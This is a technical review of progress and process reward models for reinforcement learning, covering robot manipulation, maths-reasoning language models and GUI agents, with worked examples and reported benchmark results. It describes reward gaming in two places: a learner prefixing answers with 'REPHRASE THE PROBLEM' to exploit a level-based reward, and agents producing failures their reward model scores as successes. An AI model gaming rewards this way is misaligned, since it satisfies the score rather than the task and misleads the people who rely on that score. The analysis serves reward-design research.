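Some models described as values don't discount. Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, train a "goal-conditioned value" with a formula that contains γ, but they set γ to 1 and give each chunk of actions a reward of −1. The value is therefore minus the number of chunks left, a form of steps-to-go.

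The model maps the current image and a goal image to points in a 32-dimensional space, and the distance between them represents the time left. The progress score for a chunk of actions has the same form as the advantage that Amin and colleagues use, so it rewards progressing faster than expected. In simulation, Qing and colleagues add this progress score to a score for whether the whole attempt succeeded.

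Training gives outcomes that are better than predicted more weight than worse ones, in a ratio of 7 to 3, so this value leans towards the faster continuations in the data rather than the average demonstrator's. The data later include the learner's own attempts. A failed attempt has no goal image, so training uses its last frame as the endpoint. When scoring the attempt, the method instead measures progress towards an average of successful endings.

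On LIBERO, the policy trained with the progress score succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on the success score alone. On four harder two-armed tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 79%. The two systems also used different methods in an earlier stage of training, so the progress score may not account for the whole gap. A version that predicted the time left as a plain number reached 96.5% on LIBERO, no better than the success score alone. The benefit therefore depended both on using steps-to-go and on how the model represented it.

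### What the reward pays for

The discount factor in the labels can differ from the one the learner uses. Suppose an accurate estimator scores success at 1 and failure at 0, and an agent that doesn't discount receives the difference reward. The agent's total reward is the final score minus the starting score. The final score averages 0.70 on the fast route and 0.95 on the safe one, regardless of the γ used in the labels.

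Stopping short doesn't benefit the agent either. A scene's discounted value cannot exceed the recorded policy's chance of succeeding from it, so the agent would do at least as well by carrying on as that policy did. In the earlier plug example, pushing leads to an average score of 0.86. If the demonstrators pushed, the held plug is worth γ × 0.86, which is always less than 0.86. This reward is therefore sound if the agent has enough time to finish and the estimator stays accurate as behaviour changes. Difference rewards based on the elapsed fraction or on the steps-to-go of successful demonstrators don't have this property.

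If the learner discounts by the same γ, a route with k steps left after the shared step and success rate p earns

pγ^k × (1 + k(1 − γ)),

minus the starting score, which is the same for both routes. At γ = 0.9 this gives 0.643 for the fast route and 0.662 for the safe one, so the agent takes the safe route, although a plain success reward would favour the fast one. The switch comes at about 0.89 instead of 0.95. The difference reward pays part of the value as soon as the agent enters a route, so a long route loses less to discounting.

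Much of this depends on having failures in the data. If a goal-proximity model has learned only from successes and its score doesn't change when the last step fails, the safe route's advantage without discounting shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.01.

Setbacks lower a discounted value even when the robot can recover. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot is 10 steps from putting a cup on a shelf, with a 95% chance of success. If it drops the cup and now needs 40 steps and has a 90% chance of success, the value falls from 0.859 to 0.602, although the chance of success has fallen by only 5 percentage points. If the cup rolls out of reach, the value falls to 0. As before, the recordings have to include similar setbacks.

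If a robot slides a box that every demonstrator lifted, the value measures how well the demonstrators would have finished from the box's current position, perhaps by picking it up. In principle, the value doesn't depend on how the box got there, so the robot can earn credit for sliding it closer. But if the box ends up where the demonstrators couldn't have grasped it, even a perfect estimator of their value gives 0, although one more push might finish the task. Retraining the estimator on the robot's own attempts, labeled with their real outcomes, would correct this.

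## Progress as the probability of eventual success

A discounted value depends on both how likely success is and how soon it comes. Setting γ to 1 removes the effect of timing and leaves only the success probability p(h_t), which is the expected undiscounted return under a stated policy when success earns 1 and failure earns 0. In the two-route example, this probability is 0.70 on the fast route and 0.95 on the safe one, and the safe route's would still be 0.95 if it took 10,000 steps.

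Much of the work on this definition concerns language models that solve maths problems. A program can check the final answer, and a model can restart from any point in a solution because the text so far is the whole state. Researchers in this field call a model that scores each step a process reward model.

### Counting successful continuations

The direct way to estimate p, the probability of eventual success, is to stop an attempt partway, let the policy finish it several times from that point, and take the share of continuations that succeed. If 6 of 8 succeed, the estimate is 0.75. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to label maths solutions without human graders, with a language model writing eight continuations from every step. The soft label for a step is the share of its continuations that reached the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them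 did and 0 otherwise.

*Math-Shepherd* trained its scoring model on the hard labels because they were more convenient. A hard label records whether at least one of eight tries succeeds, so on average it is higher than p. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^8, so a step from which the policy succeeds only 10% of the time gets a label of 1 more than half the time. Rewards from this model after every step still improved a small language model from 77.9% to 84.1% on school-level word problems, compared with 81.8% for a learned reward at the end of the solution.

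Labelling a 16-step solution this way takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. If any continuation from the middle of the solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first. This takes about four checks instead of sixteen. The search can miss an error if the policy corrects it in a continuation.

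Continuations are harder to collect outside text. It is difficult to return a real cup to exactly where it was at step 50, so a robot's recording usually supplies only one continuation per moment, the one that actually happened. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also avoids restarts, for language agents that shop online, move through a grid world or craft items in a text game. It records complete attempts and labels each step with a mixture of the real outcome and the model's own predictions for later steps. On the shopping task, this used about half as many sampled tokens as continuation labels did. With the widest search, the agent succeeded 76.0% of the time using the resulting model, compared with 70.5% using the model trained on continuation labels. This comparison used hard continuation labels, so soft labels might have narrowed the gap.

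Counts are also noisy. A policy with a true success probability of 0.4 will succeed at least 8 times in 16 about 28% of the time. The noise matters more for a difference reward, which subtracts one estimate from another. With 16 continuations from each of two points and a success probability near 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 0.18, and many useful steps change the probability by much less. A trained model averages out some of the noise by learning from many similar steps.

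*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict both the success probability p and how far to trust that prediction. The model outputs a distribution over possible values of p and learns to make the observed count K likely, rather than to fit the ratio K/N exactly. The loss is large if the distribution is narrow and in the wrong place, and moderate if it is wide, almost regardless of where it is centered.

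Li and colleagues used the predictions to pick the best of 16 answers to maths problems with pictures. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard model, depending on the network they started from. Part of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalised answers with many uncertain steps. A second method stopped sampling once one answer was reliably ahead, which cut token use by up to a third. They did not train a policy on these scores. Training introduces a further error that their reliability estimate doesn't cover, because the policy being trained gradually stops behaving like the one that generated the continuations.

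### Whose success?

A success probability is always defined relative to a policy. Xi and colleagues point out that a shopping agent that clicks on the wrong product can simply press the back button. After the same click on the same page, the chance of success hardly falls for an agent that usually notices such mistakes, but it falls almost to zero for one that usually buys whatever is on the screen.

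Researchers who want to find errors in reasoning regard this dependence as a defect. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways continuation labels can mislead. A wrong step gets a high score if the policy corrects it later, and a correct step gets a low score if the policy then makes a different mistake. When seven language models were used to write the continuations, the hard labels matched human judgements on 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models did no better than small ones. When a judge model removed successes that depended on a later correction, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

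An experiment by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, shows why the purpose of the score matters. They trained process reward models on three kinds of step label and tested each model on two tasks. One was to find the first error in a solution, measured by an F1 score that is high only if the model both finds real errors and doesn't flag errors in correct solutions. The other was to choose the best of eight finished answers.

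| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Continuation labels were clearly the worst for finding errors, but they were at least as good as the others for choosing answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote did slightly better, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuations train a value model, which predicts future success, rather than a checker of the current step. Predicting future success is more relevant for an agent whose only aim is to finish the task, but it isn't enough for a proof that someone has to rely on.

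### Why ordinary steps earn nothing

Under the policy that defines it, the success probability doesn't change on average from one step to the next. Before the policy acts, its chance of success is already the average over the actions it might take:

p(h_t) = Σ_a π(a | h_t) × p(h_t, a),

where p(h_t, a) is the chance of success after action a. The expected difference reward is therefore zero at every step.

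In the earlier plug example, pushing works 80% of the time. If the robot still has a 30% chance of success after the plug falls, its probability of success while holding the plug is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. A good push raises this probability by 0.14, and a bad one lowers it by 0.56. The expected change is zero because 0.8 × 0.14 and 0.2 × 0.56 are both 0.112.

An action receives a positive reward on average only if it is better than what the policy usually does. Suppose the policy takes each route half the time, so its chance of success at the start is 0.825. Entering the safe route then gives a reward of 0.125, and entering the fast route gives −0.125. By contrast, an accurate elapsed-fraction estimator gives a demonstrator a positive reward for almost every ordinary step.

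With a frozen estimator, a learner that improves on the original policy earns a positive reward on average. Retraining the estimator on the learner's new behaviour brings the average back to zero.

*RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to reduce the number of continuations needed to collect training data for agents that shop online or write database queries. It estimates the expected final score after the agent's last action, then tries candidates for the next action until one has an estimate at least as high. Such a candidate must exist, because the possible next values can't all lie below their own average. If the last action scored 0.6 and the candidates score 0.3 and then 0.7, sampling stops, and the agent learns to prefer the 0.7 action to the 0.3 one. Because the rule stops at the first estimate that is high enough, it tends to pick actions whose estimates are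 too high by chance.

The zero average also explains why success probability is a poor measure of how far along a task is. A phone agent that sets alarms correctly 95% of the time starts at 0.95, before touching the screen. Doing everything right adds only 0.05, while one irreversible mistake can lose 0.95. For an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, nearly all the reward comes from the few steps that turn a likely failure into a success. In the earlier robot example, dropping the cup undid most of the visible work but lowered the success probability only from 0.95 to 0.90.

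### Rewarding Progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a process reward meant to increase the number of correct final answers should measure the change in success probability under a policy other than the learner's own.

They first argue for the change using beam search, which tries several next steps from each of a few partial solutions and keeps the best results. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position. Ranking by the level of p keeps the harmful step and drops the useful one, because that level depends on the earlier steps as well as the new one.

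Measuring the change in success probability under the learner's own policy, the obvious choice, adds no information. Standard reinforcement learning from final outcomes already makes each action more or less likely according to how it compares with the learner's average. Adding this change makes the expected update larger without altering its direction.

Setlur and colleagues therefore bring in a second policy, the prover, which completes the learner's partial solutions. Each step gets the score

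learner's chance after the step + α × (prover's chance after − prover's chance before),

where α sets the weight of the prover's opinion. In training, the real outcome of each solution stands in for the first term.

A weak prover is useless if it fails from every starting point, because its chance of success stays near 0 whatever the learner writes. A very strong prover can solve the problem from the question alone, so its chance of success stays near 1 and barely changes, whether the learner's step is excellent or pointless.

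Rewarding the *level* of a strong prover's chance of success is worse than rewarding the change in it, because a pointless step then earns almost the full reward. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the level, the learner began its answers with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and training repeatedly got stuck on this habit across runs. The step earned a high reward because a prover that could already answer the question could still answer it after the restatement. Rewarding the change gives the same step a reward of about zero.

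A useful prover lies somewhere in between. One family of candidates is the learner itself with K attempts at each problem, counted as a success if any attempt is right. If the learner's own chance is p, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table compares two possible steps, after which the learner would succeed 10% and 20% of the time:

| Attempts (K) | Prover's chance after the worse step | After the better step | Gap |
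|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts widen the gap, while 32 nearly close it, and in the beam-search experiments four worked better than either 2 or 32. More generally, the paper's theorem guarantees a larger improvement when the prover's scores vary more across the learner's possible steps, and a smaller one when the prover and the learner rank those steps in opposite ways. The theorem doesn't require the prover to be the better policy. For the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover was more helpful than the 27-billion one.

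The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models on competition maths. Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers on more than 300,000 partial solutions to predict the provers' chances of success, basing each label on 20 continuations. Beam search with these verifiers was over 8 percentage points more accurate than sampling whole solutions and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. It also reached the same accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less computation.

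In reinforcement learning, adding the change in the prover's probability of success at each step to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 points over the outcome reward alone. The learner also reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. This is partly because an outcome reward discourages every step of a wrong solution, while the change in the prover's probability can still encourage good early steps. The best prover for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter learners was the initial 2-billion-parameter model, which both learners surpassed almost immediately.

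Setlur and colleagues' method differs from the difference reward of the earlier sections because it credits each step with its own change in the prover's chance of success and ignores the changes that follow. Over a whole solution, an exact prover's changes add up to the outcome minus its starting chance, so an agent rewarded with the undiscounted sum would have an incentive to get the answer right. When each step is credited separately, the prover's change can outweigh the learner's. With α = 5, the weight they used for the smaller learner, the method still encourages a step that lowers the learner's own chance by 0.3 if it raises the prover's by 0.1. They know of no automatic way to choose good provers as the learner changes.

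Xi and colleagues applied the idea to agents, calling the success probability "promise" and its change "progress". Their model is still trained to output the promise, with an extra penalty when the change between consecutive predictions doesn't match the change between the labels. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would incur neither penalty, so the extra one doesn't alter what the output represents, but it penalizes errors in step-to-step changes more heavily. Removing the extra penalty lowered performance on the agent tasks.

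Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to visit a login page before it can post a comment, and say that this temporarily moves it away from its target. The visit does take the agent further from the comment page, but an accurate success probability wouldn't fall, provided the policy usually takes the right steps after logging in.

### Fluent wrong answers

A solution can look promising for most of its length and still be wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to maximise an expression in four variables. The model assumes without justification that all four are equal, reasons coherently from there, and gets 3/4 instead of (1 + √5)/4, which is about 0.81. An existing process reward model gave this solution 0.736 out of 1.

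Poor predictions can give a failed solution a high score, but so can averaging. The score for a solution was roughly the average of its step scores, with a deduction for sudden swings. If a policy has a 90% chance of success until a fatal last step in a 14-step solution, a perfect estimator would score it 0.9 thirteen times and then 0, for an average of 0.84. A reward based on the change in score between steps would subtract the full 0.9 at the last step.

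The PROGRS method, introduced in the same paper, keeps the averages but corrects them. For each problem, it takes the model's wrong answers and subtracts their mean process score from each of them. In the example, the mean was 0.643, so the neat wrong answer kept a bonus of only 0.093. Correct answers keep their full scores. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after training with eight attempts per problem:

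| Reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 31.3% | 14.6% |
| Outcome plus raw process scores | 67.8% | 30.8% | 20.2% |
| Outcome plus corrected scores (PROGRS) | 74.9% | 35.1% | 22.1% |

Raw scores helped on one of these benchmarks but not on the other two. They also led to longer answers on some of the harder problems, up from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens on one set, without making those answers more accurate.

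Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract only from wrong answers, which widens the gap between wrong and right answers and so amounts to a larger outcome reward. They describe the subtraction as a way to reduce noise without changing the expected update, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every answer. Some of the improvement may come from the larger reward. They compared several other ways to use the process scores, but they didn't test giving correct answers the same extra credit without process scores.

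### Finished now or finished eventually

The chance that a task will eventually succeed differs from the chance that it is already complete. When the robot is holding a plug at the socket, the chance of eventual success is 0.86, but the chance that the plug is already in is 0. When a cup is balanced on the edge of a shelf, the task can be complete for now but likely to fail before the episode ends.

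*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the task is complete now. It gives a general-purpose vision-language model the video so far, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word. This method needs no extra training and avoids asking the model to write a percentage, which many openly available models do badly.

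This definition doesn't involve a policy, because whether a plug is in its socket doesn't depend on which policy acts next. A perfect judge would therefore give no credit until the task was complete, so it would score both routes in the two-route example the same until the last step. In practice, the score is useful as a progress signal partly because the model is an imperfect judge. It assigns intermediate probabilities when the evidence is unclear, and these rise gradually as the scene comes to resemble a finished one.

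Taking the logarithm makes a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so faint early signs of completion can count as much as completion itself. Chen and colleagues used such differences to weight how closely a robot should copy each part of a demonstration, and capped the largest weights. Across six tasks on a real arm, this worked better than copying every part equally, and in one case it raised successes from 7 in 10 to 10 in 10. They didn't use the score as a reward for learning by practice.

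To draw progress curves, they also rescale each episode so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest about 1. These curves can't serve as a live reward because the highest score isn't known until the episode ends. The curves would also be misleading for failures, since the best moment of a hopeless attempt gets nearly the same score as a success.

### No reason to hurry

Success probability does not measure how long a task takes. If a robot can wait without lowering its chance of finishing, its reward for waiting is 0. A robot that can restart immediately after a failure completes more tasks per hour by taking the fast route, but the success probabilities of 0.70 and 0.95 do not reflect that.

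A deadline changes this, because success then depends on time. With a limit of 8 steps, the fast route keeps its 0.70 chance of success, while the safe route takes 11 steps and its chance falls to 0. A limit also lowers the shopping agent's chance when it has to use the back button, though by less. Xi and colleagues allow it six actions per purchase, so a wrong click and a return use up a third of them. The estimator therefore needs the time remaining as an input. If it has only the camera image or the current page, it will keep giving 0.95 to a route that can no longer succeed.

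The learner's discount factor doesn't bring back a preference for speed in the two-route example. The agent receives the change in success probability, p, as soon as it enters a route. After that, p stays constant until the last step, where the expected change is zero. The expected return is therefore 0.70 for the fast route or 0.95 for the safe one, minus the starting probability, so the safe route is better whatever γ is. With the difference rewards from earlier sections, as with a plain success reward, the fast route became the better choice below some value of γ. That doesn't happen here because the agent receives the reward for choosing a route when it makes the choice. This result holds exactly only while the agent succeeds on each route as often as the policy used to estimate p.

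### Time-outs, setbacks and new routes

With an exact estimator and no discounting, the difference reward adds up to the outcome minus the chance of success at the start, so the policy that maximizes it is the one most likely to succeed. This holds only if the final score is the real outcome. A robot that holds its plug at the socket until time runs out has failed, and its final score should be 0. If the estimator doesn't account for the episode ending, the final score stays at 0.86, which equals the average final score from pushing. Any overestimate while the robot is holding the plug there then makes never pushing score higher than pushing. Designers can prevent this by replacing the last prediction with the recorded result.

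Using the success probability itself as the reward at every step tends to favor longer routes, as state-score rewards usually do. The total reward would be 3.5 on the fast route and 10.45 on the safe one, mostly because the safe route is longer.

When an agent undoes some of its work, it loses credit in proportion to the drop in its probability of success. If a robot drops a cup that it can easily pick up, its progress might fall by 0.05, then rise by the same amount when it picks the cup up again. If drops also matter because the cup could break, the definition of success has to include an unbroken cup. As with discounted value, the estimator needs data that include similar setbacks.

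If a robot slides a box that everyone else lifted, the estimated probability of success may drop during the slide, as a discounted value would. But the final score is 1 once the box is in position, so later gains offset the drop, and without discounting the slide earns the same total reward as a lift. Under the step-by-step credit in *Rewarding Progress*, later gains don't offset an earlier loss in this way. A learner that finds a method its prover can't complete is penalized for the steps that lower the prover's chance of success, and only the outcome term can make up for that penalty.

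## Progress as the fraction of subtasks completed

Success probability is a poor guide to how much of a task is finished. Counting the finished parts is more direct. If a task has K subtasks with weights w_1 to w_K, and C_m is 1 when subtask m is complete and 0 when it isn't, progress is

p = (w_1 C_1 + … + w_K C_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K).

If all subtasks have equal weight, an agent that has finished three of four scores 0.75, regardless of how long it took or how likely it is to finish the fourth. The formula leaves open who lists the subtasks, whether their order counts, whether the agent loses credit for undoing one, and how the score changes while a subtask is under way. Systems differ in these choices, which affect the reward at least as much as the formula does.

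### Subtasks listed by people

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, listed the subtasks of folding a T-shirt by hand. Annotators watched each demonstration and marked where every subtask began and ended. They discarded demonstrations that lacked a listed subtask, and the researchers excluded any with serious mistakes. The weight of a subtask is its average share of the demonstration time. Within a subtask, the label rises evenly with time:

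label = weights of finished subtasks + (weight of current subtask × share of its time elapsed).

Each of the two sets of demonstrations has its own list of subtasks. The shorter list has five: grab the shirt (5%), move it to the centre (5%), flatten it (25%), fold it (55%) and put it in the corner (10%). The longer list merges the first two and splits the folding into five movements. A flat but unfolded shirt scores 35% on both lists. With equal weights, it would score 60% on the shorter list and 25% on the longer one. If labels were based on the fraction of time elapsed, the same shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the operator took to flatten it.

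Weighting by time keeps the scale stable, but it still partly defines progress as the fraction of time elapsed. If an operator pauses while flattening the shirt, the label keeps rising, although it can't pass 35% until the shirt is flat.

The trained SARM model first predicts the current subtask, then the progress within it. On 36 real attempts, it correctly sorted 35 into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 27 for a *ReWiND* model trained on elapsed time. In one failed attempt, the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and put it in the corner anyway. *ReWiND* gave the final scene a high score, while SARM's score reflected the state of the shirt.

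Chen, Yu and colleagues then used the rise in progress over each stretch of a demonstration to decide how closely a policy should copy it. The table shows successes in 12 attempts:

| Training method | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all demonstrations equally | 1 | 0 |
| Copy only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weight by *ReWiND* progress | 6 | 3 |
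| Weight by SARM progress | 10 | 8 |

SARM clearly did better than copying with equal weights, but 12 attempts are too few to be sure that it beats *ReWiND*. The weighting also favours fast demonstrations. A stretch of 25 actions gets full weight if progress rises by more than 0.01, which is the pace of a run lasting about 90 seconds. Only about 5% of the demonstrations were that fast.

Annotating every new task is laborious. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the task-specific stages with 21 general action types that recur across tasks. Their model still recognises the current stage and uses it as an input, but its training label is −(T − t)/T, which they found easier to adapt to attempts of varying length. This label is the fraction of the attempt that has elapsed, minus 1, so it does not depend on how many stages have been completed.

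### Subtasks listed by a model

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, have a vision-language model write the list from the instruction and the first image. The steps are in order, so the number of the current step shows which ones are finished. If a is that number and q is the progress within the step, from 0 to 1, the score is

p = ((a − 1) + q) / K.

A robot halfway through the third of four steps scores (2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625. A weighted version gives each step its own weight instead of an equal share.

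The number of completed subtasks can be hard to determine from a single image. In one task, a robot moves each of three red blocks to a green mat and back to its original position, working from left to right. An image of the robot carrying the middle block doesn't show whether the left block has already been moved and returned. If two moments look the same but differ in progress by δ, a model that sees only the current image must give both the same score, so its average error over the two is at least δ/2.

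Even models that see the earlier video have trouble estimating progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested five existing progress models on 120 robot episodes, and their average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 on a 100-point scale. When a robot had to press a button eight times, one model gave nearly the same score after every press. The researchers then gave each model the current step and its start and end points on the scale, and the errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7. Part of this improvement came from supplying the correct starting score. When each model started a step from its own previous estimate instead, the errors ranged from 4.7 to 17.1.

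ProgressCompass automates this help. One vision-language model names the current step and describes what should change when it is complete. Robometer, used without further training, scores only the frames since that step began. A second vision-language model checks for the expected change before the system moves on. This reduced Robometer's average error from 25.4 to 9.3. Without the description of the expected change, the checker often failed to confirm finished steps, and the number of stalled episodes rose from 7 to 40.

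The researchers measured accuracy and did not train a policy on the scores. One drawback of using the list as a live reward would be that the model can add or remove unfinished steps during the attempt. If a robot has finished two of four steps and the model adds a fifth, progress falls from 0.5 to 0.4 although the robot has done nothing wrong.

### Recipes from successful runs

For agents that operate phone screens, *ProgRM* (2025) derives the list of subtasks from recordings of successful runs. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of actions that two runs share in the same order, even if other actions come in between.

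Suppose the task is to bookmark an article about baking bread. In one run, the agent taps the search box, types a query, opens the article, scrolls down and taps the bookmark button. In another, it taps the search box, types a similar query, opens the article, goes back, reopens it and taps the bookmark button. The labels are made in four steps:

1. Group similar runs. The similarity of two runs is the length of their common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter run, here about 4/5. Typed text can match approximately. Every pair in a group must have a similarity above 0.6, so different ways of doing the task end up in different groups.

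2. Extract a "recipe" from each group, consisting of the actions that its runs have in common. Here the recipe is to tap the search box, type the query, open the article and tap the bookmark button.

3. Compare each run, successful or not, with the recipe it completes most fully. The actions that match are its key steps.

4. Label each key step with its position in the recipe divided by the recipe's length. The four key steps get 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Every other action keeps the label of the key step before it.

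A 7-billion-parameter language model then learns to predict the labels from the instruction, the actions so far and the current screen. The agent's reward is the change in predicted progress from one step to the next.

*ProgRM* tested this on tasks in the WikiHow app, which also supplies its own milestones. Those milestones provided a second set of labels to compare with the recipes. All the agents started from a model that had learned to copy successful runs and completed 56.00% of the 150 test tasks. The last column of the table shows how many of all 150 runs were failures that the reward model judged successful:

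| Reward during training | Tasks completed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome only | 58.67% | 22.00% |
| Progress from recipes | 59.33% | 7.33% |
| Progress from the app's milestones | 62.00% | 1.33% |

The recipe agent completed 89 tasks and the outcome agent completed 88, so the experiment does not show that recipes improve task success. Even the milestone agent's lead of five tasks over the outcome agent could be due to chance. The milestone agent reached 67.33% with 50% more training, but the other agents did not get this extra training.

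The difference in false positives is much larger. The number of successes in each row matches the agent in that row, so each reward model apparently judged the agent trained on its scores. The comparison is less direct because the models judged different runs, but it also tests whether an agent has learned to produce failures that its own reward model accepts. The outcome model accepted 33 of its agent's 62 failures.

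The recipe model made some of the same mistakes. When the task was to give an article a thumbs-up, agents trained on either predicted outcomes or recipes sometimes gave it a thumbs-down, and their reward models sometimes gave these runs high scores. The right and wrong runs differ by one tap, so even a correct label would give the wrong run credit for everything before that tap.

A recipe records what successful runs have in common, which may not be what the task requires. If the agent that produced the runs always scrolled down before tapping the bookmark button, scrolling becomes a key step and earns a full share of the reward. The recipe can also omit a necessary result if the runs achieved it through different actions.

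Labelling by position can also overstate progress. If an agent opens the wrong article and taps its bookmark button, that tap can match the last action in the recipe. The formula then gives the tap a label of 1, even if no other action matches.

*OS-Themis* (2026) instead defines a milestone as an intermediate state that the task requires, such as having the camera preview open before taking a photo. Its language models must explain why each milestone is necessary. They then use the milestones to judge the whole attempt as a success or failure, so the agent gets no partial credit.

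### Verified milestones

A stricter approach is to check the result of each subtask directly. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to work through a series of images and remember what they found. In one task, an agent reads the words "JAG", "owed" and "think" in three images, stores them, and has to say which image contained "think" once the images are no longer visible.

This task has eight subtasks: three readings, three stored records, one retrieval and the final answer. A program with access to the correct evidence checks each one, so progress is computed rather than learned. A subtask counts only if its check passes and all the subtasks it depends on count too. One agent stored all three words but retrieved only the record for "JAG" and gave the wrong image. It still completed six of the eight subtasks, or 75%.

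The agent's reward is the change in progress, minus a fixed amount for an invalid action, a failed tool call or a wrong answer. If it loses a verified subtask and then regains it, the two changes cancel, although any errors along the way still reduce its reward. Losing a subtask also cancels the subtasks that depend on it, so a corrupted record can lose the agent more than one share. (The training reward keeps some credit for records that a search has already found.)

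Chen, Qin and colleagues prove that, without discounting, only a difference reward makes every such loop worth zero. Let F(x, y) be the reward when progress goes from x to y, and write h(x) for F(0, x). Going from 0 to x and back must be worth zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 must also be worth zero, so

h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0,

which gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

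They compared this reward with one that gives the current progress as a reward at every step, which also rewards an agent for staying in a partly finished state. Both versions started from the same 3-billion-parameter model. The agent completed every subtask in 25.8% of 500 test episodes with the difference reward and 22.6% with the accumulated one. The 95% interval for the gap was 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. An agent with only the deductions for errors completed every subtask in 23.8% of episodes.

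The 2-point gain over no progress reward amounts to only ten episodes. The agent without a progress reward completed a larger share of subtasks on this test, 54.1% compared with 51.8%. On a separate set of 200 episodes, however, the difference reward did better on both measures. Removing the dependency rule lowered full completion by only three episodes in 500.

The full method had a clearer effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. Besides the new reward, it gives each action its own credit instead of giving every action in an attempt the same credit. The table shows how often the model completed every subtask in 200 episodes:

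| Reward | Same credit for every action | Separate credit for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Change in verified progress | 54.0% | 60.0% |

The progress reward added about 6 points with either way of assigning credit. Full completion counts the same subtasks as the reward, so final-answer accuracy is a fairer measure. It rose from 58.0% with the standard method to 67.5% with the full method.

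### How partial credit shrinks a difference in success

In the two-route example, suppose the four milestones have equal weights and the last one is success. Every failed attempt then stops at 0.75. The expected totals from a difference reward are

fast: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.925

safe: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.9875.

When failures happen only at the last subtask, the difference in reward is the difference in success multiplied by that subtask's weight. If the weight is 0.25, a 25-point difference in success becomes a difference of only 0.0625 in reward. With 20 equal subtasks, the difference in reward would be 0.0125, which a small error in the estimator could hide.

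Chen, Qin and colleagues prove a related bound for their reward. If α is the weight of the final answer and R is the expected total, the chance of full completion is at least

1 − (1 − R)/α.

With α = 1/4, the bound gives exactly 0.70 for the fast route and 0.95 for the safe one, because failed attempts on both routes complete every milestone except the last. With 20 subtasks, an expected total of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that the agent ever finishes the task, since it could earn that total by completing only the first 19 every time.

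A larger final reward restores the difference. If success earns an extra 1 on top of the milestones, the totals become 1.625 and 1.9375, which differ by 0.3125. Giving the last milestone more weight also helps. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the totals for the two routes differ by 0.175.

Partial credit can also make the wrong action optimal. When the robot holds its plug at the socket, pushing works 80% of the time and otherwise the plug falls. If the task is divided into four equal subtasks, the held plug might score 3/4 and the fallen plug 1/4. Pushing then has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, which is better than stopping at 0.75. If the task is divided into ten subtasks, the held plug might score 9/10 and the fallen plug 3/10, as in the original example. Stopping (0.9) then beats pushing (0.86), but an extra reward of more than 0.05 for success would make pushing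 better.

The extra reward for success may need to be much larger when success is rare. Suppose one policy succeeds 5% of the time and completes no subtasks when it fails, while another succeeds 2% of the time and completes three of four subtasks when it fails. The在 second policy earns an average of 0.755 from the milestones and the first only 0.05, so the extra reward has to exceed 23.5 before the first policy earns more overall. At that size, the milestones contribute little to a successful run's reward, although they can still distinguish between failures. Exact shaping avoids having to choose the size of an extra reward.

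*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) shows that a partial-credit reward for reasoning has the same best policies as a reward for the outcome alone if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The plug example doesn't meet this condition, because even the best policy sometimes fails. Similarly, the proof for *ViStep-RL* shows that a complete, error-free run earns more than any other run, but when no policy can complete the task every time, the policy with the highest average reward may not be the one that succeeds most often.

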